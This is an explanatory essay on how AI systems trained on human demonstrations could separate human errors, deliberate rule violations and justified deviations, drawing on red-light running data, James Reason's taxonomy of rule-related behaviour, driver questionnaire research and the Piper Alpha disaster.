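# Telling errors, deliberate violations and justified deviations apart when AI learns from people

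## The problem and the two ways of learning from people

Many AI systems learn how to act from records of what people did. Driving systems learn from human driving, robot arms from people who guide them through a task, and language models from text that people wrote. But people make errors, break rules on purpose, and occasionally break a rule because the circumstances call for it. A system should learn something different from each case, even though all three may look the same in the data.

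### One act and four drivers

A driving log records that a car crossed the stop line and entered a junction while the light was red. Four different drivers could have produced this same record. The first never saw the light. The second saw it turn yellow and wrongly judged that the car was too close to stop. The third was late for work and knowingly drove through the red light. The fourth pulled forward over the line to let an ambulance with its siren on pass from behind.

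| Driver | Why the car entered on red | What a learner should take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | Did not see the light | Nothing about the driver's wishes |
| Misjudging | Got the stopping distance wrong | A correct aim, badly pursued |
| Hurried | Wanted to save time | A fact about what this driver wants, but not about what the rules allow |
| Making way | Cleared a path for an ambulance | An exception that holds only under certain conditions |

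The first two drivers made errors, which are unintended departures. The hurried driver committed a violation, which is deliberate and has no good excuse. The driver who made way for the ambulance also acted deliberately, but this was a justified deviation because it was right in the circumstances. Traffic law uses the word "violation" more broadly. Hu's *Red light running*, a summary for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, counts any entry after the signal has turned red as a violation, whatever the driver intended.

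The inattentive driver did not choose to run the light, so running it is no evidence of whether that driver cares about red lights, though it may be evidence about attention. The misjudging driver had a sensible aim, roughly to stop wherever the car can stop safely, but estimated the distance poorly. A machine with better sensors would have braked if it had adopted that aim, but would have run the light if it had copied the driver's action.

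The hurried driver made a real choice, which is evidence of how that person weighs a few minutes against a risk. It is poor evidence of what other people permit, or even of what the driver believes is acceptable. Hu cites a 2023 telephone survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in which 81 percent of drivers called it very or extremely dangerous to go through a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped safely, and 27 percent had done it in the past 30 days. These figures add up to 108 percent, so at least 8 percent of drivers had both called it dangerous and recently done it. Calling an act dangerous is not quite the same as calling it wrong, but it is close enough to show that a person's conduct can differ from the rules they endorse.

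The ambulance case is harder than it looks. A learner that concluded "go on red" would have missed the driver's reason, and even the rule "go on red to let an ambulance through" holds only in some places, because the same act may be excusable in one country and an offence in another. In the United States, according to Hu, making way for an emergency vehicle may be a ground for appealing a camera ticket. British guidance is stricter. The Highway Code tells drivers to let emergency vehicles pass while complying with all traffic signs, and *Be Blue Light Aware*, advice from the English ambulance service SECAmb, takes this to mean that drivers should not make way if they would have to break the law to do so. The RAC, a British motoring organisation, warns that jumping a red light for an ambulance, even at low speed, can bring a £100 fine and three penalty points.

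The US Federal Highway Administration's *Understanding Red-Light Running* reports that the researcher Bonneson divided drivers who run red lights into intentional violators and unintentional ones, who could not stop or were not paying attention. The distinction is useful to traffic engineers because enforcement works best on the intentional group, while changes to the junction work best on the unintentional one.

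It is hard to establish how common each kind is, even when police ask drivers for their reasons. The same chapter describes a study of 306 crashes at 31 junctions with signals, in three states, where police reports gave a reason for running the light in 139 cases. In 40 percent of these the driver had not seen the signal, in 12 percent the driver had mistaken it for green, and in only 8 percent the violation was intentional. The Federal Highway Administration cautions that the reasons are self-reported and cannot be checked, and that few drivers will admit to intent. Crashes may also underrepresent intentional violations, since a driver who runs the light on purpose may well look first. In another 25 percent of the cases, the driver "tried to beat" the yellow. Some of these drivers presumably meant to cross legally and misjudged the time they had, while others were in a hurry and did not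 much care, so this category mixes the second driver with the third even though the police recorded a reason.

### Demonstrations, norms, policies and rewards

A *demonstration* is a record of what a person did in a situation, which developers use as training data. For a car, the record might pair the situation (camera images, speed and position) with the driver's action (how they moved the wheel and pedals). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes collecting such data from a person who steers a simulated character by keyboard. At every time step, the computer stores the current state and the key the person chose, but not the person's reasoning.

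The word is slightly misleading, because it suggests that somebody is showing how the thing should be done. An instructor who guides a robot arm is doing that, but the four drivers were not, and neither are most of the drivers recorded in a large driving dataset. Similarly, a false sentence in a language model's training text may be a typing error, a lie, or a falsehood told to protect a friend, and few of the people who wrote such sentences meant to teach a machine anything.

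A *norm* is a rule, written or unwritten, about what people may or must do in a situation. "Stop at a red light" is a written norm. "Let one car merge in front of you when two lanes become one" is, in many places, an unwritten one. A *policy*, in the technical sense, is a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every situation the machine might meet. It determines what the machine will do, which can differ from what a norm requires. At a red light, for example, a policy might well give "stop" 199 times out of 200 and "go" once.

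A *reward* is a number that scores how good an action or its result is. A designer of a driving system might award points for progress towards the destination and deduct a few for harsh braking and many for a collision. The machine can then practise, usually in simulation, until it finds a policy that earns a high total. This training by trial and error is called reinforcement learning.

*Imitation learning* produces a policy from demonstrations. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a program compares the action its current policy would give in each recorded situation with the action the person took, and adjusts the policy to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the two mostly agree. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's use in driving back to ALVINN, an early neural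 network that turned camera images directly into steering commands. The method treats whatever the person did as the right answer. Santana states the assumptions behind this openly: the expert acts optimally, and a program can read the correct action for a situation directly from the data. All four drivers at the junction go, so the method takes "go" as the right answer from each of them.

*Reward inference*, or inverse reinforcement learning in most of the technical literature, takes in the same demonstrations and gives out a reward. The program searches for a way of scoring under which the recorded behaviour would have been a good choice. If a driver regularly gives up half a minute to avoid a hard stop, for instance, a reward that fits the driver will put a high price on hard braking. A second step then trains a policy on the inferred reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. Chrysomallis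 and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the contrast as one between "how" an expert solves a task and "why" the expert behaves that way. (They class reward inference as a branch of imitation learning. The narrower usage, in which imitation means copying actions, keeps the two apart.)

Inferring a reward has two advantages over copying people's actions directly. The reward can apply on roads where nobody recorded a demonstration, and a machine that plans better than the person did may also serve the person's aims better, as the driver who misjudged would have wanted. But the method assumes that people act at least roughly in accordance with what they want, and the inattentive driver did not do so on that occasion.

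Researchers have applied both methods to the social side of driving. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) cites some studies that copy human drivers directly and others that infer how much drivers value courtesy, or how much weight they give other people's outcomes relative to their own.

### Why developers use human conduct at all

Although human conduct is mixed, having a person demonstrate a task is sometimes easier, more efficient or safer than the alternatives. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. A programmer can specify the right action for every situation, but this quickly becomes unmanageable. An engineer can write a reward function by hand, but preferences are hard to express mathematically, and a machine that maximises the function may exploit it in ways nobody intended. The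 machine can also learn by exploring for itself, but this is costly and sometimes dangerous. A self-driving car, for example, can't be allowed to learn by running red lights.

Another reason, probably the more important one for driving, is that nobody has written most of the norms down. Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) observe in *HAVA* that many of a society's norms exist as laws or rules, but even more are unwritten. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) gives examples from the road, including yielding conventions, lane-change etiquette and eye contact, and notes that they vary between cities and cultures. A flash of the headlights can mean that a driver is giving way or claiming priority, depending on where they learned to drive. A programmer who wanted to code all these norms by hand would struggle even to list them.

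The companies that build self-driving cars give much the same account. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, as saying that the company gave up its older, hand-built design because "codifying human values was really difficult". Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his examples, such as whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Elluswamy also argues that machines trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value". That follows only if people's conduct faithfully expresses their values. It may do so when they drive around puddles, but the survey figures above are evidence against this at red lights. A large fleet does not solve the problem by itself, since more hours of driving bring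 in more hurried and inattentive drivers along with the careful ones.

The robotaxi company Waymo also relies on data. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its large models learn what is relevant in a scene from data "rather than brittle human priors", but a separate system then checks every path the car proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo evidently does not expect learning alone to make its cars follow the written rules.

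Varys and colleagues found a reason for such caution in simulated traffic. They built one agent with only explicit rules, one with only norms learned from data, and one with both. The agent with only rules drove unsocially. The agent with only learned norms could choose to break a safety or legal norm, because nothing in its training marked those norms as more serious than social ones. They add that nobody can verify that a neural network has learned all the important norms.

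Unwritten norms are also hard to learn from behaviour. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, point out that in interaction data these norms are mixed with measurement errors and ordinary variation in behaviour, and that they depend too much on context to fit easily into a reward. The researchers therefore had 96 people play a simplified game in which one player controlled a pedestrian and another a car, both heading for the same crossing. Players earned points for passing first, with a small penalty for every change of speed and a heavy one for a collision. The researchers compared the encounters that went well with those that went badly, using 3,456 encounters in all. In the good ones, the outcome became clear early, one player claimed priority while the other yielded, and the player with the advantage of position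 or speed tended to go first. Language models given these principles in their instructions coordinated better with people than the same models without them. However, the comparison depended on a score for every encounter, which logs from real streets don't contain.

Researchers who study learning from demonstrations know that demonstrators have flaws. Gammelli and colleagues warn that imitation may disappoint if the expert is "suboptimal or inconsistent", and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that suboptimal experts can introduce errors which the learner then reproduces. But "suboptimal" is too coarse a term for the four drivers. It covers the inattentive, the misjudging and the hurried driver alike, although a machine should learn something different from each. It does not fit the driver who made way for the ambulance, which was arguably the best action available, even though that driver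 also appears in the log as a car that ran a red light.

Which of these distinctions can a learner recover, and from what evidence? The learner would have to find out whether the driver meant to enter the junction, whether a machine should share the driver's aim, and whether anything in the situation made the entry right. It might have only a record of the act, or it might also have a long history of the driver's behaviour or a fuller record of the scene that includes the ambulance. Perhaps the driver braked hard a moment later or explained afterwards what had happened, and perhaps the developers gave the machine the text of the traffic law.

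## Errors and deliberate violations

Safety researchers were classifying human failures long before anyone trained a machine on large driving logs, because different failures need different remedies. Much of their vocabulary comes from the British psychologist James Reason. It separates what people do by accident from what they do on purpose, which is one of the distinctions an AI learning from people would need.

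### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Errors can be classified by whether the plan or its execution failed. A *slip* is an action that did not go as the person intended. A *lapse* is a failure of memory or attention that leaves an intended step undone. In both cases, the plan was sound. In a *mistake*, the person carried out the plan as intended, but the plan was wrong.

*Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), illustrates slips, lapses and mistakes with one accident each. In the slip, a chemist calculating quantities accidentally transposed the figures, so a reaction ran with only 70 percent of the base it needed, and the resulting explosion destroyed the plant. In the lapse, a tanker driver who had almost finished filling his vehicle went to answer a telephone, then came back and drove away with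 the hose still attached. In the mistake, an operator expected a tank to take about 30 minutes to fill because he did not know that it now had a wider inlet pipe, so he ignored the high-level alarms and the tank overflowed.

Drivers do the same kinds of things. The wiper, lights and red-light examples in this table come from slides by the oil company Shell (2004).

| Kind | Did the act go as intended? | Was the plan sound? | Example |
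|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | No, the driver did something else | Yes | Switches on the wiper instead of the indicator |
| Lapse | No, the driver left something out | Yes | Parks and leaves the lights on |
| Mistake | Yes | No | Takes a detour round a traffic jam and joins a longer queue |
| Violation | Yes | Perhaps, for the driver's own purposes | Jumps a red light to save time |

The last row is included because the two questions do not identify violations. Jumping a light can be a good plan for getting home early. Telling a violation from an error also requires asking whether the person knew they were departing from a norm. Of the four drivers at the junction, the inattentive one had a lapse and the one who misjudged the stopping distance made a mistake, while the other two knew they were departing from a norm.

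The 1999 guidance counts an act as an error only if it led to an undesirable outcome. HSE's shorter web guidance drops that condition, which makes it better suited to machine learning. A driver who misses a red light has made the same error whether or not a pedestrian was crossing, and most errors in a driving log will have had no consequences.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three levels at which people control their actions, and HSE assigns each kind of error to one of them. At the *skill-based* level, people perform practised actions with little conscious attention, as experienced drivers do when they steer and change gear. Slips and lapses happen at this level, often because something has diverted the person's attention. An example is a driver trying to pull away from a traffic light in third gear.

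At the *rule-based* level, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a remembered rule, such as "at this distance from a yellow light, keep going". The rule may not fit. A driver used to long yellow phases at home may apply it in a town where they are short, and enter the intersection on red. At the *knowledge-based* level, the person has no suitable rule and must reason the problem out, perhaps to plan a detour through unfamiliar streets. Bad reasoning also produces mistakes.

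HSE notes that even the most experienced, well-trained and motivated people make skill-based errors, so a developer who keeps only the data from expert drivers will keep the experts' slips too. *Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 1998), a paper on rule-breaking in the oil and gas industry, points out that someone who slips can often detect it and recover, whereas someone making a mistake believes they are doing the right thing and may ignore evidence to the contrary. Mistakes may therefore be harder to spot in a log than slips, because they may look exactly like confident choices, with no sudden correction to reveal the error.

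### Violations and their kinds

A *violation* is deliberate, but the person who commits it usually wishes no harm. (Hudson and colleagues class violations as a fourth form of human error. HSE keeps the word "error" for what nobody intended.)

Reason became interested in violations after the explosions at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in 1986. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008), he describes how the operators made one serious slip, letting the reactor's power fall below the level they needed, and then repeatedly and deliberately departed from safe procedure just before the explosions. They wanted to finish testing an electrical device, itself designed as a safety measure, and did not intend to destroy the reactor.

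Reason sorts violations by the same three levels as errors. *Routine* violations are habitual shortcuts at the skill-based level. He gives the example of muddy tracks across a city park, which show where people walk between the bus stop and the underground station. Such habits are common where the official way is clumsy and people are rarely punished for ignoring it. A driver might, for example, roll slowly through a stop sign on an empty street. *Optimising* violations also belong mostly to the skill-based level, but they serve some goal other than the task itself. For example, a driver who needs to get from A to B may also enjoy the speed. Reason mentions mariners who sail closer to an approaching ship than they need to, to show off their handling, and adds that this has contributed to several collisions.

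*Situational* violations happen when people find it hard or impossible to do the job within the rules. In Reason's example, British Rail's rule book prohibited shunters, the workers who couple wagons together, from staying between the wagons while an engine pushed one set towards another. They had to wait until the wagons had stopped, but sometimes the shackle was too short to reach across when the buffers were fully extended. The shunter could then couple the wagons only by standing between them at the moment of contact, when the impact briefly compressed the buffers. In the last years of British Rail, buffers trapped and killed what Reason calls an unacceptable number of shunters each year.

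He also explains that rules get into this state because the people who write procedures usually respond to an accident by prohibiting whatever action contributed to it. The range of permitted actions therefore shrinks as a technology matures, but the range of actions the work requires may not. In a study of Dutch railways that HSE cites, 95 percent of the workforce thought they could not finish the work on time if they followed all the rules.

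*Exceptional* violations are rare and happen in unfamiliar circumstances, typically when something has already gone wrong. Reason describes two people inspecting an oil pipeline. One jumps into the inspection pit and collapses in hydrogen sulphide fumes. The other has been trained to radio for help and stay out, but jumps in and collapses too. The second jump is hard to call deliberate, since Reason attributes it to a "primitive impulse". Hudson and colleagues accept that exceptional violations can be either conscious decisions or instinctive reactions, so some of them don't fit the definition of violations as deliberate.

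Different kinds of violation are evidence of different things. A driver who speeds for fun probably likes driving fast. But when a shunter stands between moving wagons, this mostly shows that the shackle was too short, and a program that inferred that shunters do not mind standing there would be badly mistaken.

For violations that people do think about, Reason lists the perceived benefits and drawbacks. The benefits are an easier way of working, saved time, excitement, getting the job done, a chance to show skill, meeting a deadline and looking macho. The drawbacks are an accident, injury to oneself or others, damage and the expense of repairing it, punishment, loss of a job or promotion, and the disapproval of friends. People are likely to violate when the benefits seem larger. The benefits often seem larger because they are immediate, while the drawbacks are remote and an accident is unlikely.

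This weighing of benefits, such as saved time, against costs, such as the risk of a crash, looks similar to the reward that a program for reward inference tries to recover. But people act on the benefits and costs they perceive, and their perceptions may be wrong. Reason reports that habitual violators on the road overestimate their control over risky situations, underestimate the chance of bad consequences and rate themselves as more skilled than other drivers. In a study he cites, young men put their chance of becoming a victim of street crime at about a seventh of the true figure. So a driver who speeds may care about safety as much as anyone but be mistaken about the danger. A program that assumed the driver knew the real risk would then underestimate how much they care about safety.

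A developer cannot avoid violations by choosing skilled demonstrators. According to Reason, the people most likely to bend rules are young men who think highly of their own abilities, and they may be relatively experienced and not especially prone to error.

### What drivers report about themselves

If errors and violations have different causes, people who commit many errors need not commit many violations. Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990) tested this in *Errors and violations on the roads* with the new Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, which asked 520 drivers to judge how often they committed various errors and violations. They found three fairly robust factors, or groups of items whose answers rise and fall together from one person to the next: violations, dangerous errors and relatively harmless lapses. Violations declined with age, but errors did not. Men of all ages reported more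 violations than women, while women reported more harmless lapses or, as the researchers add, were more honest about them. Reason and colleagues concluded that violations need to be explained by motives and social influences, and errors by how people process information.

In *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, Parker, Reason and colleagues (1995) surveyed more than 1,600 drivers and found results consistent with the same three types. They also showed that people's answers were reliable over time.

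This evidence supports the distinction between errors and violations better than the distinctions among slips, lapses and mistakes. Parker and colleagues describe the questionnaire's "errors" as misjudgements and failures of observation, which fall under more than one of the definitions above. These errors differ from their "lapses" mainly in that they endanger other people.

The number of factors is also a matter of choice. De Winter, Dodou and Stanton (2015), in *A quarter of a century of the DBQ*, review studies that settled on three or four, and argue that two, errors and violations, are the easiest to interpret and generalise. Even these two are not independent. Among 975 newly licensed British drivers, the scores for errors and violations had a correlation of .52, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Drivers who admitted to many violations thus tended to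 admit to many errors as well. De Winter and colleagues cannot tell whether the same people really do both or whether some respondents simply tend to agree with whatever is on the page. (In driving simulators, the relation may even be slightly negative.)

For machine learning, the wording of the items matters more than the number of factors. *Information vs situation*, a study about trust in autonomous vehicles, includes an abridged version of the questionnaire. One item describes checking the speedometer and finding that one is "unknowingly" above the legal limit, and another describes deliberately disregarding the speed limit late at night or very early in the morning. Respondents know which of these they have done and can report it under the matching item, but a log of the car's speed could contain the same entry for both. The clean division between errors and violations therefore depends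 on drivers reporting their own intent.

The factors also describe drivers rather than single acts. A driver with a high violation score is more likely than others to have run a particular red light on purpose, but may not have seen it.

### Whether reported violations predict accidents

Parker and colleagues found that drivers who reported more violations were more likely to have accidents, whereas reported errors and lapses did not predict accidents. This seemed to confirm that the questionnaire measured two different things, one of them dangerous, but later evidence is less clear-cut.

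De Winter and colleagues pooled studies that compared drivers' questionnaire scores with the accidents they reported. The correlation with accidents was .13 for violations (57,480 people in 67 samples) and .09 for errors (66,028 people in 56 samples). The square of a correlation is the share of variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, so even the violation score accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in reported accidents.

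The difference between the two scores is much clearer for speed. Violation scores had a correlation of .24 with recorded vehicle speed, while error scores had one of −.08. Most of the weight in the .24 estimate comes from a single study of more than 5,000 drivers by TRL, the British Transport Research Laboratory, in which the site influenced drivers' speed more than any other factor. Still, if both scores measured only a general willingness to admit to bad driving, it would be odd for violation scores alone to rise with speed.

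Part of the reason why the accident correlations are so small is arithmetic. Suppose that each driver has a fixed liability, meaning the number of accidents to expect from that driver over the survey period, and that the accidents then happen at random at that rate. Let *m* be the average liability. If many drivers have a low liability and a few a high one, in the pattern that statisticians call an exponential distribution, then the variance of liability across drivers is *m*². The number of accidents that drivers actually have varies more than this, because luck adds a further variance of *m*. Liability therefore accounts for a share *m*²/(*m* + *m*²) of the variance in accidents, and its correlation with them is the square root of that share:

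r = √(*m* / (*m* + 1))

This is the highest correlation a questionnaire could be expected to reach, even if it measured liability perfectly. De Winter and colleagues obtained the same curve by simulating five million drivers. With 0.5 accidents per driver, a typical figure for three years of self-reports, the ceiling is .58. With 0.16, a typical figure for three years of official records, it is .37. In the second case, about 86 percent of drivers would have no accidents, including many dangerous drivers who were lucky.

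Rarity only partly explains the .13, though. The studies in the pool averaged 0.56 accidents per driver, which puts the ceiling at about .60. De Winter and colleagues add that liability changes over time, that no single trait can capture it, and that the ceiling is lower if drivers differ less than the exponential pattern assumes. For instance, the ceiling is .38 with 0.5 accidents per driver and liability spread evenly over a range.

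The researchers also tested the argument on real data from 975 new drivers, who had answered the questionnaire four times in their first three years of driving. In a single survey, the average correlation with self-reported accidents was .14 for violations and .11 for errors. When the researchers combined all four surveys, so that each driver had more accidents to count, the correlations rose to .24 and .19.

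Anders af Wåhlberg and his co-workers have another explanation for such correlations, which is that the same person reports both the violations and the accidents. Somebody who forgets things easily or wants to look good will report fewer of both than a candid person, so the two answers will correlate even if violating has no effect on accidents. Researchers call this common method variance. In *The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents*, af Wåhlberg, Dorn and Kline (2011) checked for it by using accidents that somebody else had recorded, in four samples of private and professional drivers. The questionnaire predicted the accidents that drivers reported but not the ones on record.

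In *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor*, Af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman (2015) re-analysed the wider literature and added many unpublished results. They found much larger effects in studies of self-reported accidents than in studies of recorded ones. They put the true correlation between violations and accidents below .07, "probably very close to zero". De Winter and colleagues' average correlations with recorded accidents are similarly small, at .04 for violations (seven samples) and −.03 for errors (four samples).

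De Winter and colleagues reply that recorded accidents are even rarer than self-reported ones, so their correlations have to be smaller still. In one of the studies, only 24 of 651 motorcyclists had a crash on police record. This is a fair point about that study, but it does not explain the 2011 results, because recorded accidents had higher averages than self-reported ones in those samples. Combining the four surveys does not settle the matter either. Someone who is evasive in one survey is probably evasive in the next, so combining them would strengthen a correlation whether it was genuine or came from reporting style.

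The better reply is that violation scores also agree with things that drivers didn't report about themselves, such as recorded speed. Drivers with a recent history of driving under the influence also have higher violation scores than other drivers, but similar error scores. The sceptics' own data also weaken their case. In *Real or Imagined*, Barraclough, af Wåhlberg and colleagues surveyed 214 motorists twice over two months. Those keenest to make a good impression reported much less bad driving, but this wish had no such correlation with crashes and offences. A bias has to affect both answers to create a false link between them, so this one probably did not, although it certainly distorts the scores. Poor memory or some other habit of answering might still create a false link.

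Instruments in cars have since supplied some of the missing evidence. De Winter, Dreger and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship between the Driver Behavior Questionnaire, Sensation Seeking Scale, and recorded crashes*, used SHRP2, a large American study that recorded people's everyday driving. Violation scores had small correlations with crashes, and small to moderate ones with near-crashes and measures of driving style. We would expect this pattern if violations matter but crashes are too rare to show it clearly.

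Thomas, Welsh and Morris (2024) compared the answers of 96 European drivers with recordings of 131,462 trips. The drivers' answers about their choice of speed seldom matched how they drove. Both the violation score and the error score had a highly significant relation to speed, but they explained little of it compared with the traffic and other features of the situation.

Newer validation work has done little to settle this dispute. *Updating the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ)* (2026) presents a Spanish version with added items on phone use. The answers fitted the four-factor model, were stable over time, and agreed with those on two other questionnaires, the Dula Dangerous Driving Index and the Driving Anger Expression Inventory. But those are also self-reports, so a respondent who distorts the truth on one may do so on all three.

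The claim that violation scores predict accidents is therefore weaker than the early work suggested. The distinction between errors and violations has held up better because it does not depend on a link to accidents. Errors and violations also vary differently with age and speed, which is hard to explain if they are the same thing.

### The offshore platform study

Much more impressive figures come from oil and gas workers. The manual *Bending the rules II* describes field studies that Leiden and Manchester universities carried out for Shell to understand why people deliberately break procedures. In one, researchers compared two explanations using data from 182 North Sea operators and supervisors.

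The researchers called their preferred explanation the Behavioural Cause Model. According to Hudson and colleagues, four factors dominated it. Workers were more likely to violate if they expected to have to bend the rules to get the work done, if they felt able and experienced enough to manage without the procedures (the researchers call this "powerfulness"), if they saw opportunities for shortcuts, and if the work was badly planned. Together these factors explained 64 percent of the variance in violating. In other words, predicting each worker's level of violating from these factors would give a total squared error 64 percent lower than guessing the average for everybody.

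The rival model assumed that people are lazy and break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them. It explained 20 percent, and adding it to the four factors raised the total to only 67 percent.

Hudson and colleagues say that supervision and punishment explained little about violations because Shell's companies had already dealt with those matters, so extra effort there would not help much. If supervision was good everywhere, differences in supervision could not explain why some workers violated more than others. This limits how well the result generalizes to other settings. Punishment might matter a good deal more on a road with no police or cameras.

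A larger problem is how the researchers measured violations. Reason writes that the four factors predict "actual violating behaviour", but neither he nor Hudson and colleagues mention anyone watching the workers or checking records. Hudson and colleagues describe predicting rule-bending from people's answers to questions about the four factors, and in an earlier offshore study the researchers asked people about their own history of violations. The violations behind the 64 percent figure were almost certainly self-reported too, so af Wåhlberg's objection applies fully.

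One of the factors, expectation, is also nearly the same as the outcome it predicts. Reason defines it as a person's estimate of how likely they are to perform a behaviour, "such as violating". People who say they will probably break a rule are naturally the ones who say they have broken it. The study supports the view that workers who violate mostly see themselves as getting the job done, and Hudson and colleagues stress that most had good intentions. But the study does not show that a worker's answers to four questions can predict what they will do on the platform.

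### Four hard cases

Speeding without noticing is an error, usually a lapse of attention, but official statistics do not separate it from deliberate speeding. In police records that de Winter and colleagues discuss, speeding offences fall with age, while offences at signs and signals stay about constant after age 30. They suggest that older drivers often commit sign and signal offences unintentionally, because their eyesight and ability to divide attention have declined. If so, a recorded sign or signal offence is more likely to be an error when the driver is old than when the driver is young.

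Breaking a rule out of ignorance can also look like a deliberate violation. HSE warns that people often treat mistakes caused by poor training as violations. Some rules cannot be kept by effort alone. Hudson and colleagues cite the British Highway Code's instruction to remain in control of the vehicle at all times. A driver who skids on ice breaks this rule without choosing to.

Habitual violations are harder to classify as errors or deliberate violations. Suppose a driver once decided that stopping fully at a certain stop sign was pointless, and has rolled through it every morning for ten years. Reason observes that violations people first commit out of necessity can turn out to be an easier way of working, and then become part of their habitual, skill-based performance. Hudson and colleagues add that a routine violation may no longer feel like breaking a rule. At that stage, the driver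 no longer decides to roll through the stop sign, but does it as automatically as changing gear.

It still makes sense to call this a violation, because the driver knows the rule and would probably carry on if a passenger mentioned it, whereas someone who had overlooked the sign would be alarmed. But it is outdated evidence of what the driver wants, because it reflects a judgement made ten years ago, perhaps when the junction was quieter. HSE notes that new workers may pick up a routine violation from their colleagues without realising that it is not the correct way to work. For them the same act is a mistake, and a machine that learns from the group's behaviour is in much the same position.

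In other cases a violation and an error occur together, and the violation leaves no room for an ordinary error. Hudson and colleagues write this as an equation in which a violation plus an error equals disaster. They write that speeding in the desert is not a problem until the driver has to cross a windrow, a ridge of loose material along the road, and rolls the car by turning the wrong way. Reason makes the same point about driving at 100 miles an hour, when overconfidence in judging speed and distance can be fatal.

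A log of such a crash needs separate labels for the speeding and the bad steering. If a developer marks only the steering, the machine may learn to steer better at a speed it should never have reached. Marking the whole episode as a violation implies that the driver steered badly on purpose. A single act can also be both an error and a violation. The Chernobyl operators, for example, shut down safety systems on purpose, apparently without understanding the physics of the reactor. Reason calls this a mistaken circumvention, one of his twelve varieties of rule-related behaviour.

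A driver who speeds and later regrets it has still committed a violation rather than an error, because they knew the limit and meant to exceed it. But the regret affects what an observer can infer about the driver from the act. A driver who is sorry only because of the fine has not changed their mind about speeding. Another may have learned from a near miss that speeding was more dangerous than they thought, in which case the violation rested on a mistaken belief. A third may have disapproved of speeding all along but given in to the pressure of being late, and an observer could learn what tempted this driver from the speeding and what they value from the regret.

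Such people are not rare. In the earlier offshore study, 43.7 percent of respondents had recently violated rules. Hudson and colleagues divide these into 29.6 percent of respondents who were comfortable with it and 14.1 percent who were not, so about a third of the violators disliked what they had done. Another 33.8 percent of respondents, more than half of those who had not violated rules, would have had no great problem with doing so. A learner that inferred each person's attitude to rules from their conduct would have misread nearly half of the respondents.

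But a learner that knew how people felt about their actions could not simply discard the ones they regretted. Reason notes that some people feel guilty and worried about breaking a rule even when the rule is wrong for the situation.

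## When breaking a rule is justified

Safety researchers at first treated violations mainly as dangers, but Reason later took a wider view. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* starts from the premise that whether obeying or breaking a rule is good or bad depends on the local context. The rule is often at fault, and Reason reports that bad procedures lay behind nearly 70 percent of human performance problems in the nuclear industry. A procedure might be out of date, hard to find or unworkable in the situation, or the task might have no written procedure.

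### Reason's twelve varieties

Reason classifies behaviour by asking whether a rule covered the situation and, if so, whether it was a good rule and whether the person followed it. He also asks whether the behaviour was psychologically rewarding, that is, whether it satisfied the person's own goals. "Good" and "bad" describe how well a rule fits the situation. "Stop at a red light" is nearly always a good rule, but it may be a bad one for a car that is blocking an ambulance.

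| Rule for the situation | The person followed it | The person broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Correct and rewarding compliance; correct but unrewarding compliance | Incorrect but rewarding violation; mistaken circumvention; malicious circumvention |
| Bad | Incorrect but rewarding compliance; mistaken compliance; malicious compliance | Correct violation; correct but unrewarding violation |
| None | No rule to follow | No rule to break, so either correct or mistaken improvisation |

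Where a rule exists, the three yes-or-no answers give eight varieties. Reason adds two for people who act out of malice and two for people with no rule to follow.

The hurried driver at the junction committed an incorrect but rewarding violation. Reason considers these dangerous because each rewarded violation makes the next more likely. Following a good rule can be unrewarding, as when temporary lights at road works hold up a driver who can see the way ahead is clear.

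Some people follow a bad rule even when they know it is wrong, because any non-compliance makes them uncomfortable. This is incorrect but rewarding compliance. Others follow a bad rule without realising that it is wrong. Hudson and colleagues give the example of a valve-testing procedure that says "Open and close the valve". People often stop there and leave the valve closed, although the writer meant them to open it again afterwards.

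Malicious compliance means following rules in order to cause disruption. British train crews in dispute with their employer used to work to rule, which included taking every break they were due but did not usually claim. They endangered nobody, but by the end of each day the trains were scattered all over the country, even though a record of the crews' conduct would have shown nearly perfect compliance.

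Whether an act was rewarding does not determine whether it was right. The driver who crossed the line to let the ambulance through committed a correct violation, or a correct but unrewarding one if crossing felt uncomfortable. But people tend to repeat what rewards them, so a large driving dataset will probably contain many more violations that saved time than violations committed reluctantly for a good reason.

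### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. The emergency procedures required everyone to gather in the galley area of the accommodation, near the top of the platform. Hudson and colleagues quote a survivor, Ed Punchard, who recalled that nobody made an announcement and that most people instinctively tried to reach the galley, where they expected a head count and instructions. They had trained to do this. But the accommodation lay in the path of a later fireball, and most of those who followed the procedure died.

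Reason calls their behaviour mistaken compliance. His example of a correct violation comes from the same night. A group of divers ignored the mustering instructions and went down to the bottom of the platform, where they used a rope and a ladder to reach a rescue boat. (Hudson and colleagues write that the survivors were those who disobeyed and jumped, so people evidently escaped in more than one way.)

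In most emergencies it makes sense to gather people, count them and evacuate them in an orderly way. The rule was a bad one for this fire, but the people in the galley may have had no way of knowing that. The divers may have seen something the others could not, in which case both groups could have acted sensibly on what they knew.

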